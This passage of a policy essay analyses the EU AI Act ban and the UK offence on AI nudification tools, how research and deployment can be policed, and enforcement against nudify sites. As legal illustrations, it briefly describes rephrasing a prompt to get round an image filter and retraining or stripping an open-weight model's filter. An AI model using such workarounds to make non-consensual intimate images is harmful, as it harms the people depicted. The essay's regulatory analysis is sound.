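That investigation raises the question of whether the EU needed a new ban. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and Vergnolle argues that this duty should have helped to prevent the scandal. The argument is strong for Grok on X but weaker for a small nudification website, which is too small to have this duty. The AI Act ban applies to both. For an AI system that is part of a very large platform, legislators made the platform's existing risk assessments the starting point for judging the system, so the new ban supplements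 the older law.

### Separate tests for providers and deployers

xAI could have argued that Grok's purpose was conversation and ordinary picture-making. To close that escape route, paragraph 5(1a) gives two ways for a provider to break the ban. The first is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material.

The second applies regardless of what the provider intended. The authority must find that the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", and that users can get it without significant technical modification. It must also find that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output and to correct misuse that people observe or report. The word "reproducible" suggests that a single isolated result is not enough.

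A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material. A clothing retailer that edits its catalogue with a badly protected tool doesn't break the ban, even if the tool once produces a nude by accident. But a marketing agency that gets around a well-protected tool's safeguards to make a nude image of an actress does break it, even though the tool's provider may have complied. This division makes sense because a retailer can't inspect a provider's filters, but it does know what it is trying to make.

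A dedicated nudification app fails the first test, whatever filters it has. Its provider could comply only by changing what the app does or by obtaining the consent of the people shown. Under recital 12, someone who supplies a tool intended for intimate images must distribute it in a way that allows that consent to be reliably collected and demonstrated. An "I have permission" checkbox would probably not be enough, since it records only the user's word.

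A general image editor with weak filters might reject the word "naked" but carry out the instruction "show her without the dress". Its provider did not intend the result, but after Grok no provider can easily call it unforeseeable. Anyone can repeat it without altering the software. The editor therefore fails the second test until the provider improves its safeguards and acts on reports of abuse.

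Open-weight models are the hardest case. A developer might release an image system that blocks requests to undress people, and a user might download it and retrain it on nude photographs until it no longer does. If the retraining is a significant technical modification, the original developer has not broken the ban. If the user only has to delete the line of code that switches on the filter, the developer's position is much weaker. The regulation does not set a threshold for "significant". Legislators accepted that corrective measures depend on how a system is released, which helps developers of open-weight models.

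If the user who altered the model offers it as an undressing website, they become a provider and fail the first test. If they keep it for private use, national criminal law applies to them instead of the Act. Publishing the model free under an open-source licence is no defence, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

The bans may still not cover people who publish only the altered parameters. They apply to AI systems, and an earlier recital of the Act explains that a model is not a system until someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A person who posts only a model file can therefore argue that they have not supplied an AI system, even if thousands of people can run the file with ordinary software.

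### Defining adequate safeguards

The article does not define "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in the provider test, so a company could spend heavily on filters and still not know whether its product is legal until an authority rules on it. A cautious company might respond by blocking lawful images too, such as medical pictures or art.

Recital 12 partly defines adequate measures. Its examples include removing dangerous material from training data, training a model to refuse, checking prompts and finished images, detecting abusive accounts, and letting people report abuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them, unless those attempts involve significant technical modification. A provider that runs its system through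 its own website may have to follow up cases of misuse, which the publisher of a downloadable system often cannot do.

This is enough to identify the worst offenders. A provider that checks neither prompts nor finished images and has no way to report abuse can hardly claim to meet the state of the art. But a provider with all three safeguards still does not know how many failures are too many. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, whereas the recital accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. The difference is large at Grok's scale. If users made three million attempts and the filters stopped 99.9% of them, 3,000 images would still get through.

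A fixed failure rate would be clearer, but legislators would have to decide which test prompts to count, companies could tune their filters to those prompts, and the permitted rate would soon lag behind the state of the art as filters improved. The vague standard is therefore defensible if authorities publish their decisions and companies can learn from them.

To prove that a system will not make child sexual abuse material, testers have to try to make it do so, which can itself be illegal. Recital 13 allows such testing where national law provides a defence for people who handle this material legitimately. A testing company must therefore check the law of each country where it works.

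When the bans took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on how they apply and invited comments until 8 January 2027 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). Such guidelines help companies and authorities read the law in the same way, but they are not binding, as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out about the earlier guidelines on the original bans. For clarification, Jarovsky refers readers to recitals 10 to 16, which were the only explanation that legislators themselves had adopted by the first day of the ban (*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

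### The UK's offence of supplying nudification tools

The UK addressed the same problem through criminal law. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence with fewer elements to prove than the EU ban.

| Drafting choice | EU ban on intimate images | UK supply offence |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Placing on the market, putting into service or using | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
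| Object | An AI system | Any "thing", including a program, a file or a service |
| Test of purpose | The provider's intended purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards | Whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the thing for this use |
| Role of safeguards | Their absence is part of the second provider test | The defendant must prove that they took all reasonable steps |
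| Exceptions for officials | Those in the AI Act as a whole, such as national security | Crime investigation, the intelligence services and Ofcom's online safety work |

The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) memorandum describes making or supplying a tool for generating fake intimate images as a strict liability offence. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant made or supplied the tool, and that a reasonable person would consider that the defendant did so for that use. They need not prove that the defendant intended anyone to misuse it. A defendant who relies on safeguards as a defence has to prove them.

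Making defendants prove their innocence on any point is controversial, because a court may convict someone who took precautions but cannot document them. The government replies that defendants know what precautions they took and can show them, whereas requiring prosecutors to prove that there were none would severely limit prosecutions. This argument is persuasive for a company with engineers and records, but less so for a hobbyist who posted a modified model online and kept no notes.

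The UK offence is the stricter of the two for dedicated tools. Making such a tool is enough to commit it, and a bare model file counts as a "thing", as does a model someone has adapted at home for their own use. Company directors and managers who consent to the offence or connive at it are also personally guilty. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains no specific defence for research. A university group that builds a nudification tool to train a detector would have to argue that it did so to prevent crime, or that it took all reasonable steps against misuse.

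It is less certain whether the UK offence covers general-purpose systems. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable person would regard a weakly filtered image editor as something supplied "for use as" a generator of fake nudes. It might be more likely to say yes if the company had watched people use the editor that way for months and done nothing than if the misuse was new. The EU's second test avoids this question because it depends directly on foreseeable results and safeguards. To get the advantages of both laws, a legislature could combine the UK's broad definition of a "thing" with the EU's test for general-purpose systems.

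### Exceptions and exclusions

Exceptions can affect what a ban covers more than its main clause does. Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act forbids live face recognition in public places for law enforcement, but allows it for three purposes. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

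Under these exceptions, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use. In an urgent case they can start at once, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the results.

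These rules place strict demands on the search but do little to protect the other people the cameras scan. To find one suspect in a railway station, the system has to scan the face of everyone who walks through. The ban therefore lets police scan a whole crowd to identify one person, though not to identify everyone in it. How large a concession this is depends on whether the harm of concern is mass scanning or mass identification.

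The ban's reach also varies by country. Police can use an exception only if their own member state has passed a law allowing it, and a state may permit fewer uses than the Act does. The ban is total in a state with no such law, but it works as a licensing scheme in a state that adopts all three exceptions.

Other limits are in the definitions, so a reader who checks only the list of exceptions would miss them. For example, restricting the ban to "real-time" use leaves out later searches of recorded footage, and restricting it to "law enforcement" leaves out scanning by shops.

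Exclusions from the whole Act exempt entire activities from every ban. Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. An intelligence agency could run live face recognition in a city square without the authorisation that police would need. If it lent the same system to the police to catch a robber, the system would no longer serve national security exclusively and the ban would apply. Outsiders may be unable to tell which purpose a camera is serving, so this boundary depends heavily on officials describing their work honestly.

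Article 2 also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product's release. The pre-release exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A company can therefore build an image model in its laboratory that would be illegal to sell, and test safeguards on it. This is useful because nobody can build a good filter without studying what it has to stop. But a leaked or stolen model could do the same harm as a released one.

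The nudification ban also has narrower exceptions. It allows virtual fitting rooms that do not expose intimate parts, and medical simulations with the patient's consent. Doctors may also use such a system on a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. These exceptions cover only uses that somebody could name in advance, so permitting a legitimate use that nobody thought of would require an amendment or a generous interpretation.

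### The review clause and the path to the 2026 bans

Legislators can plan for such mistakes by giving a ban an expiry date or requiring a review. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year and report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. This duty lasts as long as the Commission's delegated powers under the Act, which run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

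Article 112 also requires the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI supervision, to develop a method for evaluating risks and deciding which systems to add to the list. That method could eventually supply the general test the Act now lacks. A review can lead to removing a ban as well as adding one, but the Commission would need evidence about how the existing bans have worked. Section 99 of the UK Act has no review clause of its own.

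Legislators added the 2026 bans through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill the Commission had proposed to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. They referred to the annual review, but it did not prompt the bans. Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament who helped steer the bill through, led the effort to include a ban on nudification tools, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The final text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the dates of the Parliament's and Council's decisions.

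| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the bill, without a nudification ban |
| 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 | Grok produces an estimated three million sexualised images |
| 16 June 2026 | The European Parliament adopts its position, with the ban included |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves the text |
| 8 July 2026 | The Parliament and the Council sign the regulation |
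| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes it in its Official Journal |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans start to apply |

The bans took effect less than a year after the Grok episode, which is fast for EU legislation. Providers had a little over four months after publication to fix or withdraw their systems. The bill passed quickly partly because it also postponed deadlines, which governments and companies wanted.

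The UK moved faster still. The government tabled its amendment on the supply offence on 23 February 2026, and the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, as Kingsley Napley notes. The offence took effect on 29 June, but the Home Office did not publish its police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until 15 October, three and a half months later.

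## Why deployments are easier to police than research, and when they are not

The EU and UK bans on nudification tools leave most research on image generation alone. Apart from the moral reasons for treating products and research differently, there is a practical argument that products on the market are easier for authorities to find and stop than research is.

Commercial deployments are easier to police than research because they have to reach and serve strangers. A website that undresses people in photographs needs new customers, so it must advertise or appear in search results, where an investigator can find it too. It must accept a photograph from a stranger and return a result, so the investigator can upload a volunteer's picture and keep the output as evidence. If the site charges, the payment leads to a bank account or a card processor. The site has to keep doing all this to earn money,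 so an investigator who misses it at first may find it later.

Research needs none of these contacts. A team can train an image model for a year without a customer, and an inspector who visits its office might learn little, because the model's purpose may not be clear until someone builds a product with it. A ban on research also has to stop ideas from spreading. That is harder than closing a website, since anyone who has read about a method can use it.

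Once authorities know who runs a service, they can act quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. But the order stopped only one company's deployment, and Anthropic noted that the vulnerability behind the order could already be reproduced in rival systems.

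### The case for regulating use

In *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (Communications of the ACM, 2018), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed leaving AI research alone and regulating applications in areas such as transport, medicine, politics and entertainment, which he called the more practical course. He wrote that every country and every leading technology company does AI research, so a country that held back would fall behind. "AI" is also hard to define, whereas existing agencies already know how to regulate the things people use it in, such as cars.

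None of these reasons is about catching offenders. Etzioni's first rule bans AI weapons and cyberweapons, which are applications, but armies and criminals develop and use them in secret. The fact that commercial services have to advertise therefore does little to help enforce the rule.

Other advocates emphasise the limits of what a developer can know. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), argued that a model's creator can no more rule out harmful uses than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* points out, for example, that a model cannot distinguish a customer who wants help with an honest review from a spammer who wants a fake one. Fake reviews do appear in public, where a retailer or a regulator can look for them, though AI makes them harder to spot by varying the wording. Most American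 state AI bills already avoid regulating how AI systems are built, according to *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a review by the International Center for Law & Economics.

Koonin (2026), a physicist and former US energy official, makes the most detailed argument about detection in *Regulating AI Development*. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders and says that many already do. But he doubts that anyone can control the development of more capable systems worldwide, and compares three technologies to explain why.

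Nuclear weapons are the easiest to detect. They require enrichment plants or reactors that satellites can photograph, materials that inspectors can weigh, and tests that seismometers can pick up. Biological weapons need only a good laboratory, but they still leave traces. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and a government that plans to release a disease may first vaccinate its own population. Koonin finds no equivalent for AI. A model is a file that anyone can copy in seconds, and a rented cluster of computers training a mid-sized language model looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather.

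He adds that governments would have strong reasons to cheat on an agreement, because AI brings military power. They would also face pressure at home from doctors, farmers and software companies who want its benefits. Both points concern the will to enforce a limit and would apply even if detection were perfect.

Koonin compares regulating use in one country with controlling development in all of them, so his contrast is partly about jurisdiction. A worldwide ban on a use would also be hard to enforce, because a nudification site can move to a country that permits it. Within the United States, he considers some oversight of development feasible. He would require leading labs to record their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and give a government body access to the records. His paper therefore does not settle whether a national regulator would find research harder to police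 than deployment.

He would also support a few narrow international bans, for example on AI systems that design biological or chemical weapons. His template is the screening of DNA orders, which works because a would-be attacker needs a physical product from somebody else. But this screening happens after the computing is finished, and the authorities can't use it to find out who has built or used the AI.

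### What inspections give away

A government that cannot see research from outside could send inspectors, but arms control negotiators have tried this for a century, often without success. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both sides would save money by doing so, because inspections reveal too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Without that danger, a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side look, so fear of secret cheating alone cannot explain why agreements are rare. A workable agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating but not so much that it endangers the state being inspected, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

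Their model also shows when states can manage without inspectors. Suppose that one state might secretly arm while the other watches from outside. In slightly simplified notation, an agreement can last only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward the cheat stands to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. S is what the two states save between them by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is the cheat's gain from successfully arming, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. In each period, an attempt succeeds with probability λ, and the other state detects an attempt with probability τ. The discount factor δ is below 1, so future payoffs count for less.

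With invented values of 0.9 for δ, 0.1 for λ, 2 for S, 6 for G and 0.1 for k, the agreement holds if the other state would detect an attempt at least 16% of the time. If G, the gain from successful cheating, rises from 6 to 8, the required detection rate rises to about 27%. Detection need not be certain, but it has to be more likely when the gain is larger. Secret work on AI that could decide a war is therefore the worst case for an agreement, because the gain is very large and the chance of detection is low.

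Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three cases. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War although it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made other governments doubt Iraq, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits in that period covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor for itself.

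Testing a public app reveals no company secrets, because an official who uses the app sees only what any customer sees. An official who inspects a leading lab may see model parameters, training methods and unreleased products, all of which competitors and foreign spies would like to have. This problem is smaller when the inspector works for a national regulator rather than a rival state, because a government can compel a company to cooperate and can punish its own officials for leaks. But the company still has reason to fear that any outsider with access could be careless or bribed.

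Inspections are also more intrusive when forbidden and permitted work look alike. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the two were easy to tell apart, because missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

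How widely a technology is used also affects how easy it is to police. Civilian and military uranium enrichment look much the same, yet most countries admit nuclear inspectors, partly because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or its computer industry. Anti-satellite weapons were a harder case, and talks in the 1970s and 1980s produced no agreement. The Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the United States could not prove otherwise without exposing other secrets of its space programme.

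AI is hard to police because military and civilian systems can share the same code, and because the technology is spreading through whole economies, so an inspection could expose a great deal. One way around this is to regulate behaviour that outsiders can observe instead of capabilities, as an application ban does, but the authorities can then act only after a violation.

### Large training runs are hard to hide

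Koonin's description of AI research as having no outward sign fits small projects better than the largest ones. Companies train the most capable models in large data centres. *Data Centers*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, covers 99 of them, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, uses about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly enough for San Diego.

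Epoch AI tracks these sites through satellite images, building permits and company statements, without any legal power to enter them. Its database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44%, at 86 sites. Its *AI data centers* page also lists a study, done from outside China, that estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's.

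Outside observation has already exposed one violation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis data centre, which had permits for 15. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Satellite images also show substations, backup generators and rows of cooling fans, which analysts use to estimate how much power a site uses. These estimates are rough, and for the same data centre they ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300.

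But counting turbines is much easier than finding out what the computers inside are doing. Overhead images cannot show which chips a building contains, or whether they are training a model or running a chatbot for customers. The images are also more useful for tracking construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one, and a smaller data centre can occupy an ordinary office block. Epoch AI's searches begin with company announcements, news, social media and other databases, according to its *Methodology*, so it could miss a site whose owner kept quiet. In September, its database still did not cover more than half of the world's AI computing power.

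The small number of leading developers helps a regulator more than satellites do, because officials already know who the developers are and where they have offices. Ball and a co-author (2025) therefore describe a third option besides regulating models or uses, which is to regulate the few large companies that develop the most advanced AI. Such a regulator could question a company without first working out which training run was dangerous. It would still need other ways to find smaller groups. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

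Rules based on the size of a training run will also cover more companies over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, starting with xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. Yet it expected only about 11 new models that year to use more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest run. A regulator could raise the threshold each year to keep watching only a dozen projects, but it would then stop watching models as capable as those that had worried it a few years earlier.

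Some harm can also happen before deployment. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that someone can steal or leak a model that the lab considers too dangerous to release. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in 2023, although Meta had meant to share it only with approved researchers. The Centre wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to develop at all. Enforcing that rule would require inspectors inside companies, which raises the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. A company may also use an unreleased model internally, for instance to automate its research, and outsiders would be able to see only that its data centre was busy.

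### Would a complete halt be easier to enforce?

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, has claimed that stopping AI would be easier than regulating it. He has in mind an international agreement to prevent the most dangerous systems. He sets politics aside and compares how well each approach would work once governments had adopted it.

If the United States and China allowed some advanced AI projects and forbade others, inspectors would have to discover what every large group of chips was computing, and the two governments would have to keep agreeing on which projects were safe. Either could leave the agreement and start forbidden work on chips it already owned, with results in months, or in days if the work only required adjusting an existing model. Krueger proposes dismantling the supply chain for AI chips instead. Any working cluster would then be a violation, and a government that broke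 the agreement would need years to rebuild, which would give the others time to respond.

This fits the better record of total bans on weapons. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher judges a treaty to halt such development partly by whether each country could verify that the others were obeying. But a halt has to be adopted before anyone can enforce it. A reader replying to *Stop AI* called the plan to dismantle the chip supply chain close to impossible, and feared that carrying it out would do lasting damage to technological progress. Someone can believe that a halt would be easier to verify and still prefer regulation because it keeps more of AI's benefits.

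*On the political feasibility of stopping AI* responds that giving up advanced chips seems extreme only to people who don't take the danger seriously, and that the sacrifice would be worthwhile if AI had a 10% chance of causing human extinction within ten years. That may be right, but the choice then depends on the size of the risk, which experts disagree about widely, rather than on ease of enforcement.

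A participant in the exchange published as *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* expects that a halt would lead determined developers to look for other routes to advanced AI, perhaps ones designed to escape notice. Training runs are visible today because the current method needs so many chips. A ban on large clusters would reward anyone who found a method that needed few chips, and such a method would leave inspectors much less to look for.

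*Treaties, Regulations, and Research Can Be Complements*, a reply to Krueger, largely accepts the claim but objects to treating treaties and regulation as rivals. The two deal with different problems and rely on many of the same capacities. For example, officials who know where the chips are could use that knowledge to check compliance with a treaty or to enforce a national safety law.

None of this helps a national regulator who wants to stop nudification or emotion recognition. Dismantling the chip supply chain would be far out of proportion to those harms, and the models these products need already run on people's own computers. Krueger's argument does suggest that a ban is easier to enforce when it covers an application completely, because inspectors don't have to judge which instances are acceptable.

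### What past limits on research achieved

Governments have tried to restrict research before. The US government classified encryption as a munition in 1954, so exporting it without permission was a crime. Established companies obeyed in the 1990s. Netscape, for example, gave foreign users a version of its web browser with deliberately weak encryption. In 1995 a French student took eight days to break a message protected by that encryption.

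Individuals were harder to control. Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program, PGP, for free in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. In 1996 a federal court in California held that the Constitution protects computer source code as speech, a precedent that could also hinder a ban on publishing AI research. A 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000. The controls had weakened the encryption that American companies sold abroad but had not stopped foreigners from getting strong encryption.

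In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money, and in 2004 Californians voted to provide $3 billion. By comparing the field with similar research, Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated in 2012 that American scientists published 35% to 40% less than they would have without the restriction. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, after which researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners led a recovery. A funding limit can therefore slow a field considerably for a few years, but well-connected scientists find ways round it.

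In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, ten of which the National Institutes of Health later exempted. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review process for such work. Officials could easily find the projects because the government was funding them. The pause did not bind laboratories with private or foreign funding, and one cannot tell from the number of stopped projects whether others took up the work.

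Secret state programmes are the most discouraging precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and after signing it in 1972 the Soviet Union ran a hidden weapons programme for about two decades. The programme, Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, smallpox and plague. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. If a government could hide so many people for so long, another could plausibly hide an AI project inside a data centre that also does ordinary work.

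These limits had the most effect on people who needed something from others. Netscape needed lawful sales, and the stem cell and virus researchers needed government grants. Zimmermann needed neither, and Biopreparat had government backing. Likewise, a public AI app depends on strangers to use it, and a frontier training run depends on chip makers, power companies and planning officers. Someone running a downloaded model at home depends on almost nobody, although this counts as use rather than research.

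The number of actors matters as much as their visibility, because a regulator with a small staff can question five companies in depth but not five million households. Police forces are easy to find, but a person in a crowd cannot tell when police run a face recognition search on them. The table compares six activities on both measures, using estimates for a national regulator without special powers of inspection.

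| Activity | Number of actors | Outward visibility | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Thousands of suppliers | High | The product itself, by using it |
| Advertised business service, such as emotion recognition for call centres | Hundreds of suppliers or more | Fairly high: the marketing is public, but a test may require a contract | Brochures, demonstrations, accounts from customers and workers |
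| Police use | About 18,000 agencies in the United States | Low: the agency is known, its searches are not | Purchasing records, court files, any published logs |
| Use on a private computer | Potentially millions of people | Very low until someone shares the result | Shared images, or a device that police have seized |
| Internal deployment of the most capable models | A handful of developers | Low: the company and its buildings are visible, the use is not | Company disclosures, accounts from staff |
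| Frontier training run | A handful of developers | Medium: the site and its power supply are visible, the purpose is not | Satellite images, permits, chip sales |

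## Finding and stopping banned services

Nudification websites should be among the easiest AI services to police because they operate in public. Investigators find them with ordinary web searches, and officials have forced a number of them offline or out of a particular country. Officials have had more trouble identifying the owners, collecting money from them and keeping the sites closed.

Itai Tech, a small company with its registered office in Norwich, England, ran several nudification sites and went through most stages of enforcement. By the spring of 2025 it faced an investigation by the UK regulator Ofcom and a lawsuit by the city of San Francisco.

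### Finding the sites

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and online abuse, surveyed these services for *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Its researchers searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for terms related to "nudify", "undress" and "deepfake" tools, followed the links they found, and collected more links from social media posts. They checked each site by hand to confirm that it offered to sexualise an uploaded photograph. By March 2026 they had listed 181 sites.

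Nudification tools were easy to find. All three search engines returned links to them on the first page of results, often through articles recommending the "best" ones, including one on a website about crochet. The researchers also asked six AI chatbots for a list of these apps, and all six refused.

The 181 sites received over 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, according to SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic from samples. This figure probably counts someone who visited three sites three times. It also includes visitors to face-swap and photo-editing sites, some of whom wanted something harmless. But it leaves out 21 of the sites, for which SimilarWeb had no data, as well as bots on the messaging app Telegram and software on people's own computers. The figure roughly measures the market's size but doesn't show how many people made fake nudes.

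Other counts cover different sites, so they can't be combined to show a trend. Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, found 31 sites with a combined 21 million visits in May 2025. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The ten busiest sites on ISD's list had about 54 million visits a month that winter. The fivefold difference between the last two figures may reflect which sites each group tracked rather than growth in traffic. Indicator's comparison within its own sample, which is more informative, found a 4% rise in traffic to its ten sites over six months.

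### Testing a site and naming its owner

Once investigators have found a site, they need evidence of what it does. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) describes how customers sign in to each site, upload a photograph of a clothed woman and receive a fake nude. Most of the sites gave away a few images and then charged for more. The complaint states outright that one of Itai Tech's sites did this, but makes the same allegation about four others only "on information and belief", which lawyers write when they have reason to believe a claim but can't yet prove it. A recorded test of each site would have provided that proof.

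Testing has its own risks. ISD's researchers chose not to generate images, because an upload might help train the tool and a payment would fund its owner. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found a partial solution for *Dangerous by Design*, its investigation of app stores. It uploaded AI-generated photographs of nonexistent women and used only free features. A regulator could do the same and then buy credits to trace the payment.

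Website registration records usually don't show who owns a site. ISD found that privacy services hid the owner's details for 144 of the 181 sites. It also checked 28 of the busier sites for shared addresses, support emails and browser-tab icons. The icons alone linked sites into at least 12 groups that appeared to have common owners. A regulator may therefore have far fewer operators to pursue than there are sites.

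Investigators cannot always trace a company name to a person. ISD identified 14 companies, and none had a simple registration in one country with transparent ownership. One busy service was registered in both England and Belize, and its terms of use specified Estonian law. It also used separate companies to collect payments and provide the service, so an investigator who traced a payment might reach a company that denied running the site.

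Public officials can ask for information that researchers can't get. When San Francisco first sued, in August 2024, it did not know who owned some of the sites. According to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*, the city identified several owners partly by contacting the search and payment companies that the sites used. It named those owners in the complaint it filed in March 2025.

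Even a regulator sometimes cannot identify who provides a service. Howse (2026), in *Porn sites get UK age-check compliance warning as watchdog details recent fine*, reports that Ofcom fined the provider of a pornography site £630,000 without being able to identify that provider.

### What the first cases achieved

Ofcom opened its case against Itai Tech on 9 May 2025, and the company soon blocked visitors with UK internet addresses. It then missed the deadline to answer a formal information request and replied only after Ofcom issued a provisional decision in September. On 20 November Ofcom fined the company £50,000, plus £5,000 for the late reply. The company paid, and Ofcom closed the case in January 2026, according to its *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025).

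Ofcom fined the company for lacking the age checks that UK law requires of pornography sites. Supplying a nudification tool was not yet a crime, so a site that reliably kept children out could have continued making nude images from photographs of adults without breaking that rule. The fine was small compared with the £1 million and £800,000 that Ofcom imposed on two pornography companies for similar failings. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* attributes this largely to the company's decision to block UK users.

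The case had a quick effect on Itai Tech but little visible effect on its competitors. On 1 April 2026, more than four months after the fine, ISD could reach 163 of its 181 sites from the UK. Of those, two checked visitors' ages properly, 61 only asked visitors to click a button saying they were adults, and 100 had no age check. Itai Tech may not last, as it had already applied to be removed from the UK register of companies when it was fined, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*.

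San Francisco sued the owners of 16 of the world's most visited nudification sites under California's unfair competition law. That law lets officials sue businesses for breaking other laws, including those on intimate images, so the city didn't have to wait for a ban on AI tools.

Briver, a New Mexico company with two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent order not to run any such site. By June 2025, ten sites were offline or unavailable in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Many had disappeared by March, after the city sued but before any judgment. For a small operator, publicity and the prospect of a trial may matter more than the eventual penalty.

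Progress then slowed. Mantzarlis (2026) interviewed City Attorney David Chiu in February 2026 for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. By then 11 sites had closed, at least in California, and two defendants had settled. The city was still trying to serve papers on a defendant listed in the complaint as being in China. It expected default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant doesn't respond, against Itai Tech and two Estonian companies. The city may need help from courts in England and Estonia to collect money under those judgments.

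The complaint also warned that owners were likely to reopen their sites or start new ones. Two owners had already moved their undressing feature to a new address in May 2024 and assured customers that its functions and prices would stay the same.

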